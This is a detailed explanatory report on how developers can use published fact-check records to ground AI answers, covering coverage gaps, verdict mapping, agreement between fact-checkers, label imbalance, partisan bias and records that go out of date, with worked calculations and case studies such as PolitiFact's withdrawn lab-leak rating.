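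Fact-checkers may now be paying less attention to some subjects. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of organisations in the IFCN's survey that checked claims about climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5%, and the share that checked historical claims fell from 59.9% to 40.1%. The shares for all other topics fell too. These are shares of organisations, though, and those still covering a topic may be publishing more on it.

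About 30% of the claims in Guo and colleagues' corpus came from social media, judging by the web address of the original source. The true share is probably higher. Burel and colleagues note that fact-checkers often link to an archived copy of a post because the original may disappear, and an archive's address doesn't show which platform the post was on unless software resolves it. In the IFCN's survey, 78.1% of organisations named Meta's platforms among the most common sources of the falsehoods they dealt with, compared with 59.9% for X, 59.1% for TikTok and 13.9% for Telegram.

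Funding also affects which media fact-checkers look at. Full Fact released a sample of 20 recent fact checks in March 2026 and noted that many came from Meta's paid programme for Facebook and Instagram. A falsehood on a platform that doesn't pay fact-checkers may be less likely to get a record, even if just as many people see it.

### Why most false statements have no record

The 38,000 tagged articles from the first five months of 2025 average about 250 a day worldwide, across all languages. Most fact-checking teams are small. In the IFCN's survey, 61.7% of organisations had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38.3% cut staff during 2025. In FACTors, the average time between fact checks ranged from just over an hour at the fastest organisation to 19 days at the slowest.

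Better coordination wouldn't free much of this time, since fact-checkers rarely repeat each other's work. Altuncu and colleagues found 7,327 fact checks, or 6% of their dataset, that shared a claim with a fact check from another organisation. Their software matched only claims with very similar wording, so the real overlap is probably higher. In the 95-language collection, which used a slightly looser test, about 10% of claims had been checked more than once.

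With so few staff, fact-checkers mostly choose claims that are spreading widely or come from prominent people, so local politicians get much less attention. In November 2022, Erica Ryan reported for Poynter that politicians in 29 American states faced little scrutiny of what they said. Gigafact helps local newsrooms write short fact checks with a yes or no answer, and had more than a dozen members by mid-2025. Still, a chatbot asked about a candidate for a state legislature will usually find no relevant fact check.

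More than 80 fact-checking projects work in places that Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, considers particularly dangerous for journalists. The founder of Fact-Check Congo fled the Republic of the Congo after receiving threats over an investigation into a 1982 airport bombing. In the IFCN's survey, 29.2% of organisations reported pressure, restrictions or interference from government authorities in 2025. False claims by those authorities may be the least likely to have a fact-check record.

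Private messages are another gap, because fact-checkers can't search them. A rumour on WhatsApp gets a record only if it also appears in public or if someone who received it sends it to a fact-checker. Some rumours do get records. Shapiro and Baumgartner illustrate Google's search tool with a WhatsApp rumour that the Indian government was giving students free bicycles. But people can paste any private message into a chatbot, so a model may be asked about many rumours that no journalist has come across.

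Finally, as Guo and colleagues point out, fact checks usually arrive after a claim has spread. The edited video of Nancy Pelosi went 32 hours without a verdict. If people ask about a rumour mainly while it is new, many will ask before the record exists. A developer who tests coverage a year later would find the record and wrongly conclude that it was available when they asked.

### Estimating how many answers would benefit

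A record improves an answer only if it exists, the software finds it and the model uses it correctly. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions that contain a false claim. As a hypothetical example, 30% of these claims have a record, the software finds 80% of those records, and the model uses 90% of the ones it receives correctly. The number of answers that benefit is then

1,000 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 216

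Of the other 784 questions, 700 have no record, 60 have a record that the software misses, and 24 have a record that the software finds but the model misuses. The next table shows the effect of improving each rate by ten percentage points while the other two stay the same.

| Improvement | Answers that benefit | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage from 30% to 40% | 288 | 72 |
| Records found from 80% to 90% | 243 | 27 |
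| Records used correctly from 90% to 100% | 240 | 24 |

The gain from adding a percentage point to one rate is proportional to the product of the other two, so raising the lowest rate helps most. Here, a point of coverage adds 7.2 answers and a point of matching adds 2.7. It is therefore better to improve coverage first, unless a point of coverage takes more than about 2.7 times as much effort as a point of matching.

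How much a developer can improve coverage depends on why records are missing. A developer can't make journalists check more claims, but can add publishers missing from the collection, articles without tags and fact checks in other languages. If these additions covered another 8% of the questions, about 58 more answers would benefit, compared with 54 more if the system found every relevant record already in the collection. Once the developer has collected everything fact-checkers have published, further gains have to come from better matching of records to questions and better use of the records found.

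The three rates also affect each other. A larger collection contains more records that resemble a question without answering it, so the matching software may make more mistakes. Obscure claims may be harder to match than famous ones.

The figure of 216 overstates the improvement, because the model would have answered some of these questions correctly without a record. If it already got half of them right, the records would correct only 108 answers. The number it already gets right could be large, since fact-checkers often choose well-known claims.

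The estimate also leaves out questions that contain no false claim. If about 13% of questions contain one, as in Wang and colleagues' sample, there would be about 6,700 questions without a false claim for every 1,000 with one. If the software wrongly attached a record to 2% of those 6,700, it would put about 134 good answers at risk, more than the 108 it would correct.

### Measuring the rates on one's own questions

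The 30%, 80% and 90% are only examples, and the real rates will differ between, say, a medical chatbot and a general search assistant. A developer can estimate them from a random sample of users' questions, with personal details removed. If 13% of questions contain a false claim, a sample of 2,300 would include about 300 such questions. People have to identify these by researching the claims in the sample, because a search of the fact-check records would find only the claims that have a record.

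To measure coverage, they should then search by hand for a fact check of each of the 300 claims, using Fact Check Explorer, Fact-Check Insights and an ordinary web search. If they used the developer's own matching software instead, every record it failed to find would look like a gap in coverage. For each claim, they should note whether a fact check is in the developer's collection, is available only elsewhere or doesn't seem to exist. The second group shows how much the developer could gain by collecting more.

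They should also count a record as available only if the fact check is dated before the question. Repeating the search a month later shows how many of the missing records were added after the question. If many appear within days, frequent updates will help more than adding old archives.

To measure the matching rate, the developer runs the software on the questions whose record is in the collection (about 90 if coverage is 30%) and counts how often it returns the right record. To measure the third rate, the developer gives the model the right record and has people judge whether the answer uses it correctly. An answer that mentions the record but still accepts the false claim should count as a failure.

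Samples of this size give only rough estimates. With 300 questions, a coverage rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With 90 questions, a matching rate of 80% has a margin of about 8 points. The developer could find more questions for the matching test by searching the logs for words from the records, but those would be the easiest to match, so the test would overstate the matching rate.

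Each question should count separately, even if several concern the same rumour. If 50 people ask about one viral claim and one person asks about each of 50 obscure ones, a record for the viral claim covers half the questions but only one of the 51 claims. The developer should also calculate the rates separately for each major language and topic, since good coverage of political claims in English could hide a lack of records in a smaller language.

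## Comparing verdicts and measuring bias

ClaimReview publishers choose their own labels, so combined records from several publishers will mix "Half True", "Missing context" and "Misleading" with verdicts that run to a full sentence. A developer has to map these to a few common labels before counting the verdicts, comparing publishers or training a model on the records.

Researchers group fact-checkers' verdicts in different ways. Guo and colleagues sort their records into False, True and Not Clear. *Investigating Characteristics, Biases and Evolution of Fact-Checked Claims on the Web* (Gangopadhyay, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2024) studies 65,121 English claims from seven of the sites in ClaimsKG and keeps ClaimsKG's labels: True, False, Mixture and Other. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. It maps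 the verdicts to five labels, then reduces these to true and false for the test.

| Publisher's label | Guo and colleagues | Gangopadhyay and colleagues | Saju and colleagues (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly True | True | Mixture | True |
| Half True | Not Clear | Mixture | False |
| Misleading | False | Mixture | False |
| Missing context | Not Clear | Other (for "photo out of context") | Not given |

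One study counts a politician's half-true statement as false, while another counts the same statement as unclear. Percentages of false claims are therefore hard to compare across studies, even when the studies use the same records.

Every mapping also loses information. Suppose a mayor announces that burglaries fell by 10% last year. The figure is correct, but burglaries had doubled over the previous two years, so a fact-checker labels the claim "Missing context". If a developer maps this label to False, the model may deny that burglaries fell. Mapping it to True may lead the model to repeat the claim without the background. "Unclear" would also be inaccurate, because the figures are clear. It is safer to keep the publisher's verdict, show that to the model, and use the common label only for counting and balancing.

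Sometimes the label doesn't apply to the words in the record. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Datasets* (Thibault, Peloquin-Skulski and colleagues, 2024) describes a statement that PolitiFact rated false because it came with a fake video. The statement doesn't mention the video, and on its own it would be true. The researchers also looked at 100 PolitiFact claims for which GPT-4's verdict, reached with web search, differed from the label. Two human reviewers agreed that the model's reasoning was valid in 55 of them.

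Verdicts written as sentences avoid some of these problems. *Show Me the Work* (2025), an interview study with fact-checkers, notes that Full Fact and the Italian site Pagella Politica can use them to specify which part of a claim is wrong. But sentence verdicts are hard to map to fixed categories, which is probably why Full Fact has more claims in ClaimsKG's "Other" category than any of the other six sites.

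Software can do the mapping, with some errors. For FACTors, Altuncu and colleagues matched 68 short verdicts to common labels by hand, which covered 72,309 of their 118,112 fact checks. They then trained a language model on these to label the rest from the article text, and it was right on 84.9% of test articles. At that rate, about 6,900 of the remaining 45,800 labels would be wrong, although the team reviewed the 1,564 least certain ones by hand. The true number could be higher, because the model was trained on articles with short, standard verdicts but had to label articles without them.

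### How often fact-checkers agree

In *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) compared the verdicts that Snopes and PolitiFact gave to the same claims from January 2016 to August 2022. They found 749 Snopes fact checks that checked the same claim as one from PolitiFact. The ratings were the same for 521 of these (69.6%). The researchers then read the other 228 to find out why they differed.

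| Reason for the different ratings | Cases |
|---|---|
| Snopes uses finer labels, such as "Miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The outlets focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| One outlet found a claim unproven and the other found it false | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

A difference in focus can lead to different ratings, as with the claim that members of Congress gave themselves a 21% raise in 2022. Snopes and PolitiFact both found that they had not. Snopes rated the claim False, but PolitiFact chose Mostly False because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. The only real contradiction concerned a 2014 column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants, while PolitiFact took it to mean any American.

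The two outlets almost never disagreed about the facts, but a developer who works only with labels will still see them differ 30% of the time. When the researchers merged True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False, agreement rose only to 74.2%. Leaving out the 57 pairs that weren't really the same claim has about the same effect.

Other comparisons of published fact checks give similar results. Gangopadhyay and colleagues found 2,450 claims that closely resembled a claim on another site, and no case where one site rated a claim true and another rated it false. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) compared how the Washington Post and PolitiFact handled false and misleading statements by Donald Trump. The two agreed only moderately on how deceptive the statements were but never disagreed on whether they were basically true. This last result is weaker evidence of consistency than it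 seems, because the study concerned statements already considered false or misleading.

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) found that the Washington Post and PolitiFact agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods, and Lee and colleagues add that agreement was lower for ambiguous statements. Altuncu and colleagues report that the two outlets agreed on 49 of Lim's 77 shared claims. They also cite Lelo (2023), in which five Brazilian organisations agreed on 97 of 142 claims during the 2022 election.

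Agreement is also low when somebody else picks the claims. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that Renault and colleagues (2026) hired three professional fact-checkers to judge 188 social media posts that users had asked chatbots about, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news reports, experts judged whether claims in the reports were true, and their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the claims was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts can reasonably differ on what would prove that.

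Published fact checks probably show more agreement because journalists prefer claims they can settle. Outlets also read each other's work. In April 2021 Snopes gave an "unproven" rating to a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated the claim false in an article that cited Snopes. Two records with the same verdict are therefore weaker evidence than two independent investigations would be.

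### Most of the verdicts are False

In Guo and colleagues' records, fact-checkers rated 76.3% of the claims False, 19.4% Not Clear and 4.3% True. The imbalance makes sense because journalists have little time and look for claims that seem wrong and could do harm. But a model that called every claim false would be right on about 95% of the claims rated True or False.

The mix of verdicts varies a good deal between outlets. Lee and colleagues found that 28.65% of Snopes' articles had a verdict of True or Mostly True, compared with 10.95% of PolitiFact's. The American site TruthOrFiction is the only one of the seven in the ClaimsKG study with more true claims than false. The mix also changes over time. Thibault and colleagues list two datasets of PolitiFact claims, one from 2007 to 2016 and one from 2021 and 2022. They count 55.67% of the older claims as true, but 15.02% of the newer ones.

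The claims that people ask about can look very different. Wack and Warren collected a sample of replies from January and February 2026 in which users of X asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether a post was true. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. Grok makes mistakes, but in a sample, a second AI system agreed with 84.2% of its true verdicts and 79.8% of its false ones, so Grok seems to have judged some false posts true and some true posts false. If the second system's verdicts replaced Grok's, the share of true posts would be 50.2%.

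Bayes' rule shows why this difference matters. It describes how far a piece of evidence should change a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds here are the number of true claims for every false one. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a model finds a newspaper report that is ten times more likely to exist if the claim is true. If true and false claims are equally common, the odds start at 1 and become 1 × 10 = 10, so the model should assign a probability of 10/11, or about 91%, to the claim being true.

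Now suppose the model has learned from the fact-check records how often claims are true. Leaving out the unclear verdicts, its starting odds that a claim is true are 4.3/76.3, or 0.056. The same report raises them to 0.56, which is a probability of 0.56/1.56, or about 36%, so the claim still comes out as probably false despite good evidence for it. To reach 91%, the model would need evidence 177 times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

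The next table repeats the calculation with other starting odds. The figures for ClaimsKG and FakeCovid, a collection of COVID-19 claims, come from Thibault and colleagues.

| Starting odds taken from | True claims | False claims | Belief after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even split | 50% | 50% | 91% |
| ClaimsKG | 19.83% | 70.58% | 74% |
| Guo and colleagues | 4.3% | 76.3% | 36% |
| FakeCovid | 0.86% | 94.99% | 8% |

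An even split isn't always the right starting point either. A tool that sorts tips sent to a fact-checking newsroom may receive mostly false claims. But Wang and colleagues found that most of what users take for granted in an ordinary chatbot is true, so even odds would make the model too likely to treat true claims as false. Developers should choose odds that fit their own users' questions.

Language models don't calculate like this explicitly, and a model that only looks up records may not pick up their mix of verdicts. The risk is greater if a developer trains the model on the labels. But even without training, material drawn from false claims can bias a model against true ones. Guo and colleagues gave models a written briefing on persuasion techniques that are common in fact-checked claims. With the briefing, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated true claims less believable (4.82 on a seven-point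 scale, down from 5.26), while its ratings of false claims didn't fall. Adding a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false solved the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini didn't have this problem even without the reminder.

### Which subjects, countries and speakers get checked

The mix of verdicts also varies by subject. In the ClaimsKG study, about 71% of COVID-19 claims were false, as were 67% of military claims and nearly 63% of election claims. Mixed verdicts were more common than false ones for claims about business, the economy and education. A model trained on these labels might learn to predict verdicts from the subject alone, rating any vaccine claim as likely false and any unemployment claim as half true.

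Some of these differences may come from the outlets rather than the subjects. PolitiFact has the highest share of mixed verdicts of the seven sites, partly because ClaimsKG counts its "Mostly True" rating as a mixture. PolitiFact also concentrated on the economy from 2008 to 2012. Economic claims may therefore look unusually mixed because PolitiFact checked so many of them. To check this, a developer would have to compare subjects within a single outlet.

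PolitiFact and Snopes together supply 63% of the claims in the study, and both sites most often name American politicians and parties. Full Fact's most frequent names include the National Health Service and Britain's main parties, and Gangopadhyay and colleagues found that it leaned towards health. AFP's fact-checkers focused on COVID-19 in the last years of the data. A developer who relied on one of these sites would get claims skewed towards its country and preferred topics, labelled on its own rating scale.

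Outlets also choose which speakers to check. They give local politicians less attention than prominent ones, and funding can skew the choice further. *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026) notes that Meta's rules for its paid programme prohibit fact-checkers from verifying political speech. Outlets can still check politicians at their own expense, but Meta's funding has favoured checks of other people's posts.

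### Do fact-checkers favour one party?

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg accused fact-checkers of political bias, repeating an old charge that they pursue one side's falsehoods and overlook the other's. Some figures seem to support the charge. Thibault and colleagues had language models estimate the political lean of claims in their datasets. Among the false claims, 19.44% leaned Republican and 9.36% Democratic. Among the true ones, 9.5% leaned Republican and 12.12% Democratic. However, the proportions varied a lot between datasets, and not all the datasets come from fact-checkers.

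*Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) appears to find the opposite. It reports that the false statements in American fact checks were 88.1% more likely than the true ones to mention Democrats. However, the study counted who the statements mentioned, not who made them, and a false rumour about a Democrat often comes from a political opponent. Both findings could be correct, and neither shows whether the fact-checkers were fair.

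As a third measure, Altuncu and colleagues ran software that detects political bias on the full text of the articles in FACTors. They found that more of the 39 organisations leaned left than right, though a good number leaned right. They warn that the scores depend on the software's accuracy. The software may also confuse an author's opinions with the subject of the article, since a piece that refutes a conservative politician will contain a lot of criticism of conservatives.

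Defenders of fact-checkers reply that falsehoods aren't evenly spread. If one party's politicians make more false statements, a neutral fact-checker will give that party more False verdicts. This is reasonable, but the records can't confirm it. Imagine 50 False verdicts for party A and 100 for party B. Here are two ways in which that could happen:

| | False statements made | Share checked | False verdicts |
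|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral fact-checkers, party A | 100 | 1/2 | 50 |
| Neutral fact-checkers, party B | 200 | 1/2 | 100 |
| Biased fact-checkers, party A | 150 | 1/3 | 50 |
| Biased fact-checkers, party B | 150 | 2/3 | 100 |

The records are the same in both cases. They include only the statements that someone decided to check, so readers can't use them to work out how many unchecked statements were false. Comparing the share of True verdicts for each party doesn't solve this, because fact-checkers also choose which true statements to check. Agreement between outlets doesn't solve it either, since two outlets could have the same bias.

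To settle the question, researchers would have to draw a random sample of each party's checkable statements and have people judge them, ideally without knowing who made them. Fact-checkers don't choose claims at random, and they would waste most of their time if they did. A smaller study, which Altuncu and colleagues summarise, combined 313 fact checks from the Spanish outlet Newtral with interviews of its staff. It attributed the pattern to journalists' decisions rather than systematic bias. That may be right about Newtral, but interviews are weak evidence about a bias that journalists might not notice in themselves.

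Developers can measure whether their model would correct both sides' falsehoods equally often, which is more useful to them than measuring fairness. In the biased case above, the model would lack a record for 100 of party A's 150 false statements and 50 of party B's. A developer can test for this imbalance by measuring coverage separately for the false claims that favour each party. A model with web search needs a separate check, because the sources it cites can also favour one side.

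### Accuracy by language and type of claim

Even with a balanced set of records, a model may judge some claims less accurately than others. Saju and colleagues asked five models to label claims true or false without giving them any evidence. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was wrong on 49.9% of the Serbian claims it judged, 46% of the Arabic and 41.9% of the Polish, but 17.1% of the German and 12.5% of the Dutch. Arabic and Polish claims were still harder than English ones after the researchers accounted for other features, such as the claims' age and type.

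All five models did worse on claims stated as facts than on those expressed as opinions. GPT-4o, the most accurate, was right on 64.83% of the factual claims and 78.79% of the opinions, and gave no verdict on 43% of the full set. The study used GPT-3.5 to sort the claims and classed 60% of them as opinions, though many of these are probably factual claims in emotional or judgmental language. The researchers suspect that models rely on tone and plausibility, which would help with such claims because angry language often sounds like rumour.

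The mix of verdicts may also have raised the models' scores. GPT-4o did better on claims made after its training data ended (80.45%) than on earlier ones (72.57%), although its training data should have contained less information about the newer claims. Gangopadhyay and colleagues found that the proportion of false claims has risen over the years. If that is also true of this dataset, a model that tends to answer "false" would do better on newer claims even without any information about them.

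These models are old, and current ones are surely better overall. The gaps between languages may have narrowed too, but a developer should check this by measuring both accuracy and coverage separately for each language.

### Checks before using the records

Developers should first check the balance of labels. Guo and colleagues' collection has about 9,200 True records and 164,000 False ones. To balance them for training, a developer would have to discard 94% of the False records or give each True record about 18 times as much weight. Either way, outlets such as Snopes that publish many True verdicts would dominate the true half. The model could then learn to recognise Snopes' style instead of the truth, so it's better to balance the labels within each outlet, language and subject as far as possible.

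There often won't be enough True records for this, so the developer will need to add true claims from elsewhere. These claims should resemble the false ones in everything but their truth. Guo and colleagues took 40 true claims from news outlets and official sources, about the same events as their false claims and of similar length. Community Notes could also suggest candidates. Wack and Warren found 2,981 notes by X users confirming posts that someone had asked Grok about. X never displays such notes under posts, but it publishes them as data. They can't earn the "Helpful" status that other notes get from users' ratings, so somebody would have to verify them first.

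A simple test can show whether the added claims have introduced a shortcut. Thibault and colleagues trained a basic classifier to predict the verdict from only a dataset's 40 most frequent words. It did no better than chance on ClaimsKG, but it reached a macro F1 of 0.82 on IFND, a collection of Indian news claims, where guessing would give 0.50. In TruthSeeker2023, a set of tweets, nearly every tweet that mentioned a politician other than Trump was labelled "false". A developer can run the same test with only the date, the language or the publisher's name. If any of these predicts the verdict well, a language model can exploit it too.

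The developer also needs to test the choice of mapping by moving "Misleading" from False to the unclear group, doing the same with "Half True", and seeing how much the results change. If a model's apparent improvement depends on where these labels go, it may have learned little beyond the mapping.

Finally, developers should compare outlets. When two outlets rate the same claim differently, someone can read both articles to decide whether they differ on the facts, the wording or the rating scale. A majority vote among the labels would not distinguish among these. Few claims have more than one fact check (FACTors has 2,977), so it also helps to leave out one publisher at a time and test the model on that publisher's claims. A sharp drop in performance for one outlet could mean that it covers unfamiliar subjects, that its labels need a different mapping, or that its verdicts are unreliable.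 Reading a few dozen of its articles should show which.

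## Keeping verdicts current

A verdict can be correct when a fact-checker publishes it and still mislead a model a few years later. The facts may have changed, or the evidence may look different. The article may no longer be online, and the people who would have corrected it may have moved on. If fewer new records arrive each year, a growing share of the collection is old.

### The world changes

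In April 2014 the Texas politician Dan Patrick said that a rival, David Dewhurst, "currently owes more than $1 million" to vendors from an earlier campaign. PolitiFact rated this Mostly True. A copy of about 23,000 PolitiFact fact checks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, includes the claim with the word "currently" intact. A model given only the claim and the label would treat the debt as current.

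Claims about unemployment rates or office-holders go out of date in the same way. In the Hugging Face copy, for example, the speaker description next to a January 2019 statement by Donald Trump identifies him as the former president. He was president then, and has been again since January 2025. The description was correct only between his terms, when the copy was made.

PolitiFact's verdict on Dewhurst's debts isn't wrong, because under PolitiFact's published principles a ruling depends on when someone made the statement and what people could know then. The error comes from software that drops the date. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a test of AI fact-checking systems, avoids this error by giving the system a reference time with every claim. If the reference time is January 2025, whether "Alice is the CEO of Company X" counts as supported depends on who ran the company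 then, not on the day of the test.

### The evidence changes

On 15 September 2020, Li-Meng Yan, a virologist who had worked at the University of Hong Kong, told Tucker Carlson on Fox News that the virus that causes COVID-19 was "a man-made virus created in the lab". PolitiFact published its fact check the next day and rated the claim Pants on Fire, its harshest rating. Funke (2020), in *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, wrote that the virus's genetic structure ruled out manipulation in a laboratory. He cited a March 2020 article by a group of biologists and statements from the World Health Organization and Anthony Fauci, a senior American health official.

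On 17 May 2021 PolitiFact added an editor's note to the top of the article, explaining that its sources had included researchers who asserted that nobody could have manipulated the virus, and that this assertion was "now more widely disputed". PolitiFact was therefore removing the fact check from its database "pending a more thorough review". In the meantime it considered the claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". It kept the original text, including the Pants on Fire rating, below the note. In August 2026 the note was still there and the page had no new rating.

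By the time of the withdrawal, expert opinion had changed more than the evidence. In *Debating the origins of the COVID-19 virus*, published the same day, Kim and Kertscher (2021) found no hard proof of either a natural or a laboratory origin. Three days earlier, 18 prominent biologists had published a letter in Science asking for an investigation that took both possibilities seriously. Kim and Kertscher also distinguished a leak, which could involve a natural virus that infected a researcher, from the idea that scientists had engineered the virus. Yan claimed that scientists had engineered it and that the Chinese government had released it on purpose. PolitiFact had become less sure that she was wrong about the engineering, but it didn't say she was right.

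PolitiFact didn't treat all its similar fact checks alike. *Health misinformation site promotes conspiracy about coronavirus* (2020), which examined a nearly identical claim that scientists engineered the virus in a lab, received a similar note on the same day but kept its False rating. *No, Dr. Anthony Fauci did not fund research tied to COVID-19 'creation'* (Kim, 2021) also received a note and stayed at False. PolitiFact may have found "False" easier to defend than "Pants on Fire" once experts disagreed, though it gave no such reason. Another fact-checking site, Science Feedback, rates Yan's claim "Unsupported" in *No evidence that SARS-CoV-2 was engineered in a laboratory*.

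### What happened to the copies

Nobody seems to have traced the withdrawn record through the datasets that people had already downloaded. Copies made before 17 May 2021 probably still have the Pants on Fire rating, and copies made from PolitiFact's database afterwards probably lack the record. A model using either copy would not have PolitiFact's current view that the claim is unsupported and disputed, because that wording appears only in the note.

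*Not cool, calm or collected* (2023) describes a misinformation detector trained on COVID-HeRA, a set of labelled tweets. The dataset still labelled tweets in favour of a laboratory leak as misinformation, although several American government agencies had since come to favour that explanation for the origin of COVID-19. The researchers suggest that such labels may need correcting, but they trained the detector on them unchanged.

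Other researchers knew about the problem but left it to users. *MuMiN* (2022), a dataset that links fact-checked claims to tweets, makes no judgement about whether the fact-checkers' verdicts are correct, but it names the fact-checker responsible for each verdict so that users can look it up. *The False COVID-19 Narratives That Keep Being Debunked* (2021) explicitly assumes that a claim remains false once a fact-checker has declared it false.

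Two of MuMiN's creators later helped write a critique of this kind of work, *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2022). It uses the laboratory-leak controversy to argue that an algorithm could reproduce fact-checkers' mistakes. It cites a case in which Facebook automatically labelled a news article critical of the World Health Organization as misinformation, then corrected the label after the outlet complained of censorship.

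*Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024), an audit of COVID-19 misinformation in YouTube's search results, handled the uncertainty better. The researchers gave videos about the virus's origins in Wuhan a separate label, then repeated their analysis twice, treating that label differently each time. They still counted videos that called the virus a deliberately engineered bioweapon as misinformation. Developers could test any disputed group of records in the same way to see whether their results depend on how they treat it.

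### How often fact-checkers change a verdict

There doesn't seem to be a published count of changed verdicts. Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, called a reversal in 2016 "very unusual", according to iMediaEthics' *Why PolitiFact Changed its Hillary Clinton Classified E-mails Fact Check*. On 3 July that year, PolitiFact gave a Half True rating to Clinton's statement that she had never sent or received material marked classified through her private email server. Two days later, the FBI director announced that 110 of the emails had contained classified information at the time. PolitiFact first kept its rating because its policy was to judge statements on what was known when they were made. On 6 July it changed the rating to False, reasoning that Clinton herself had the information all along.

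PolitiFact published the new rating as a new article and kept an archived version of the old one. A collection that included both would give a model two different verdicts on the same statement, while a collection downloaded on 4 July and never updated would contain only the wrong verdict.

Holan also told iMediaEthics that it made little sense to keep updating fact checks that were years old. That is reasonable for a newsroom, but a count of official reversals would therefore miss most of the records that have gone out of date. The "corrections and updates" tag in the Hugging Face copy doesn't help much in finding them either. One tagged record, on crime among undocumented immigrants, was updated because a new study supported the original verdict.

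### Pages and publishers disappear

A record loses much of its value if its article goes offline. The best evidence on how often this happens is *AMMeBa* (2024), a Google-led study in which people examined 135,838 claims with ClaimReview records. The team dropped 24 claims because the fact check was no longer available when they went back to it. That suggests fact-check articles rarely disappear within a couple of years, but 24 is a minimum because the team revisited only some of the articles.

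The posts that fact-checkers wrote about disappear much more often. The researchers found that links to these posts broke fastest just after a fact check came out, then more slowly, then gradually faster again. They don't give an overall rate. They expect the most harmful posts to disappear first, since platforms remove those. They also point out that a fact check is less useful if readers can't see what it was checking. Many fact-checkers link to an archived copy for this reason, but not all do.

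The nearest comparison over a longer period is with scientific papers. *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) found problems with about 15% of links to data and methods in papers from 2011, but with fewer than 5% in papers from 2021. The rate for news sites may be higher or lower.

When a publisher closes, its articles may stay online, but nobody will correct them. The Washington Post abandoned its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, when Glenn Kessler took a buyout in July 2025. Ryan reports that Logically Facts, based in Ireland, stopped publishing the same year after it lost its income from Meta and TikTok. Data Commons tells anyone who disagrees with a fact check to contact its publisher, which won't help if the publisher has closed. Closed publishers can also drop out of new collections. Altuncu and colleagues included only active signatories of a fact-checking code in FACTors, so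 applying the same rule a few years later would leave out any that had since shut down.

### Fewer new records arrive

According to Ryan, 10 fact-checking projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. It was the first year in Duke's count in which three times as many closed as opened. The total fell slightly, from 441 at the end of 2025 to 437 on 1 June 2026, but is still more than twice what it was at the end of 2016.

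Ryan counted a drop of about 6% in tagged articles in the first five months of 2025. Google ended its fact-check display in June, so the figure can't show whether publishers then stopped adding tags. Records can dwindle even while a publisher continues to check facts. The Dispatch, a conservative American site, added only one article to its fact-check section between October 2025 and June 2026, but its editor told Duke that it had published other articles containing fact checks without labelling them as such.

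More closures are likely. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 45.3% of organisations lost revenue in 2025. Only 22.6% described their finances as sustainable, while 67.2% called themselves vulnerable. Another 8.8%, about 12 organisations, said they were in crisis, with problems such as trouble meeting payroll or a possible closure within six months. More than half got at least half their income from a single source, often a grant or Meta's programme.

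Fact-checkers' search for new income could also reduce the supply of open records. *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026) describes a talk by Peter Erdelyi, a media executive in Budapest, who suggested that fact-checkers could monitor misinformation for insurers or write guides for pharmacists. If only paying customers receive this work, it won't appear in any open dataset.

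A shrinking supply of fact-checks lowers coverage of new claims and makes the matching software more likely to return an old record because no recent one exists. It doesn't make existing records less accurate.

### How many old records might mislead

Nobody has measured what share of fact-check records go out of date each year, so any estimate has to start from an assumption. Suppose that 3% of the verdicts that still hold go wrong each year, in the sense that they would mislead someone who applied them today. After ten years, the share that misleads is

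1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 0.26

or about 26%. A collection with equal numbers of records aged from one to ten years would contain about 15% misleading records.

This assumes that every record has the same risk of going out of date, which isn't realistic. A verdict on this month's petrol price may be useless by next month, while one on what a politician said in 2015 will probably never change. The table compares this assumption with one in which a fifth of the records have a 15% yearly risk and the rest have none. Under both, 3% of records are expected to go out of date in the first year.

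| Age of the records | All have a 3% yearly risk | A fifth have a 15% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 3% |
| 5 years | 14% | 11% |
| 10 years | 26% | 16% |

Under the second assumption, a developer could fix the whole problem by re-checking a fifth of the records, as long as the software could identify them. Sorting claims by type is therefore better than discarding everything above a certain age, which would remove many good verdicts.

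The share of misleading answers will also differ from the share of misleading records. People probably ask mostly about recent claims, which would keep the share of misleading answers down, but an old rumour that returns with new details could raise it.

### Storing dates and marking time-bound claims

The developer should store the date of the claim, the date of the fact check and the date the software last fetched the page. Publishers don't always supply the first two. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removes datePublished Property From Fact Check Structured Data* (2022) reports that Google removed the fact check's publication date from its recommended fields in September 2022 because its display didn't use the date. If the record has no date, the software can usually find one in the article.

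Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) collected 75 ready-made research datasets for *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, a later version of their dataset survey, and found that only a small fraction included dates. Dates matter for accuracy as well as record-keeping. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) cites research in which a system that considered the dates of claims and evidence improved its macro F1 by 15%.

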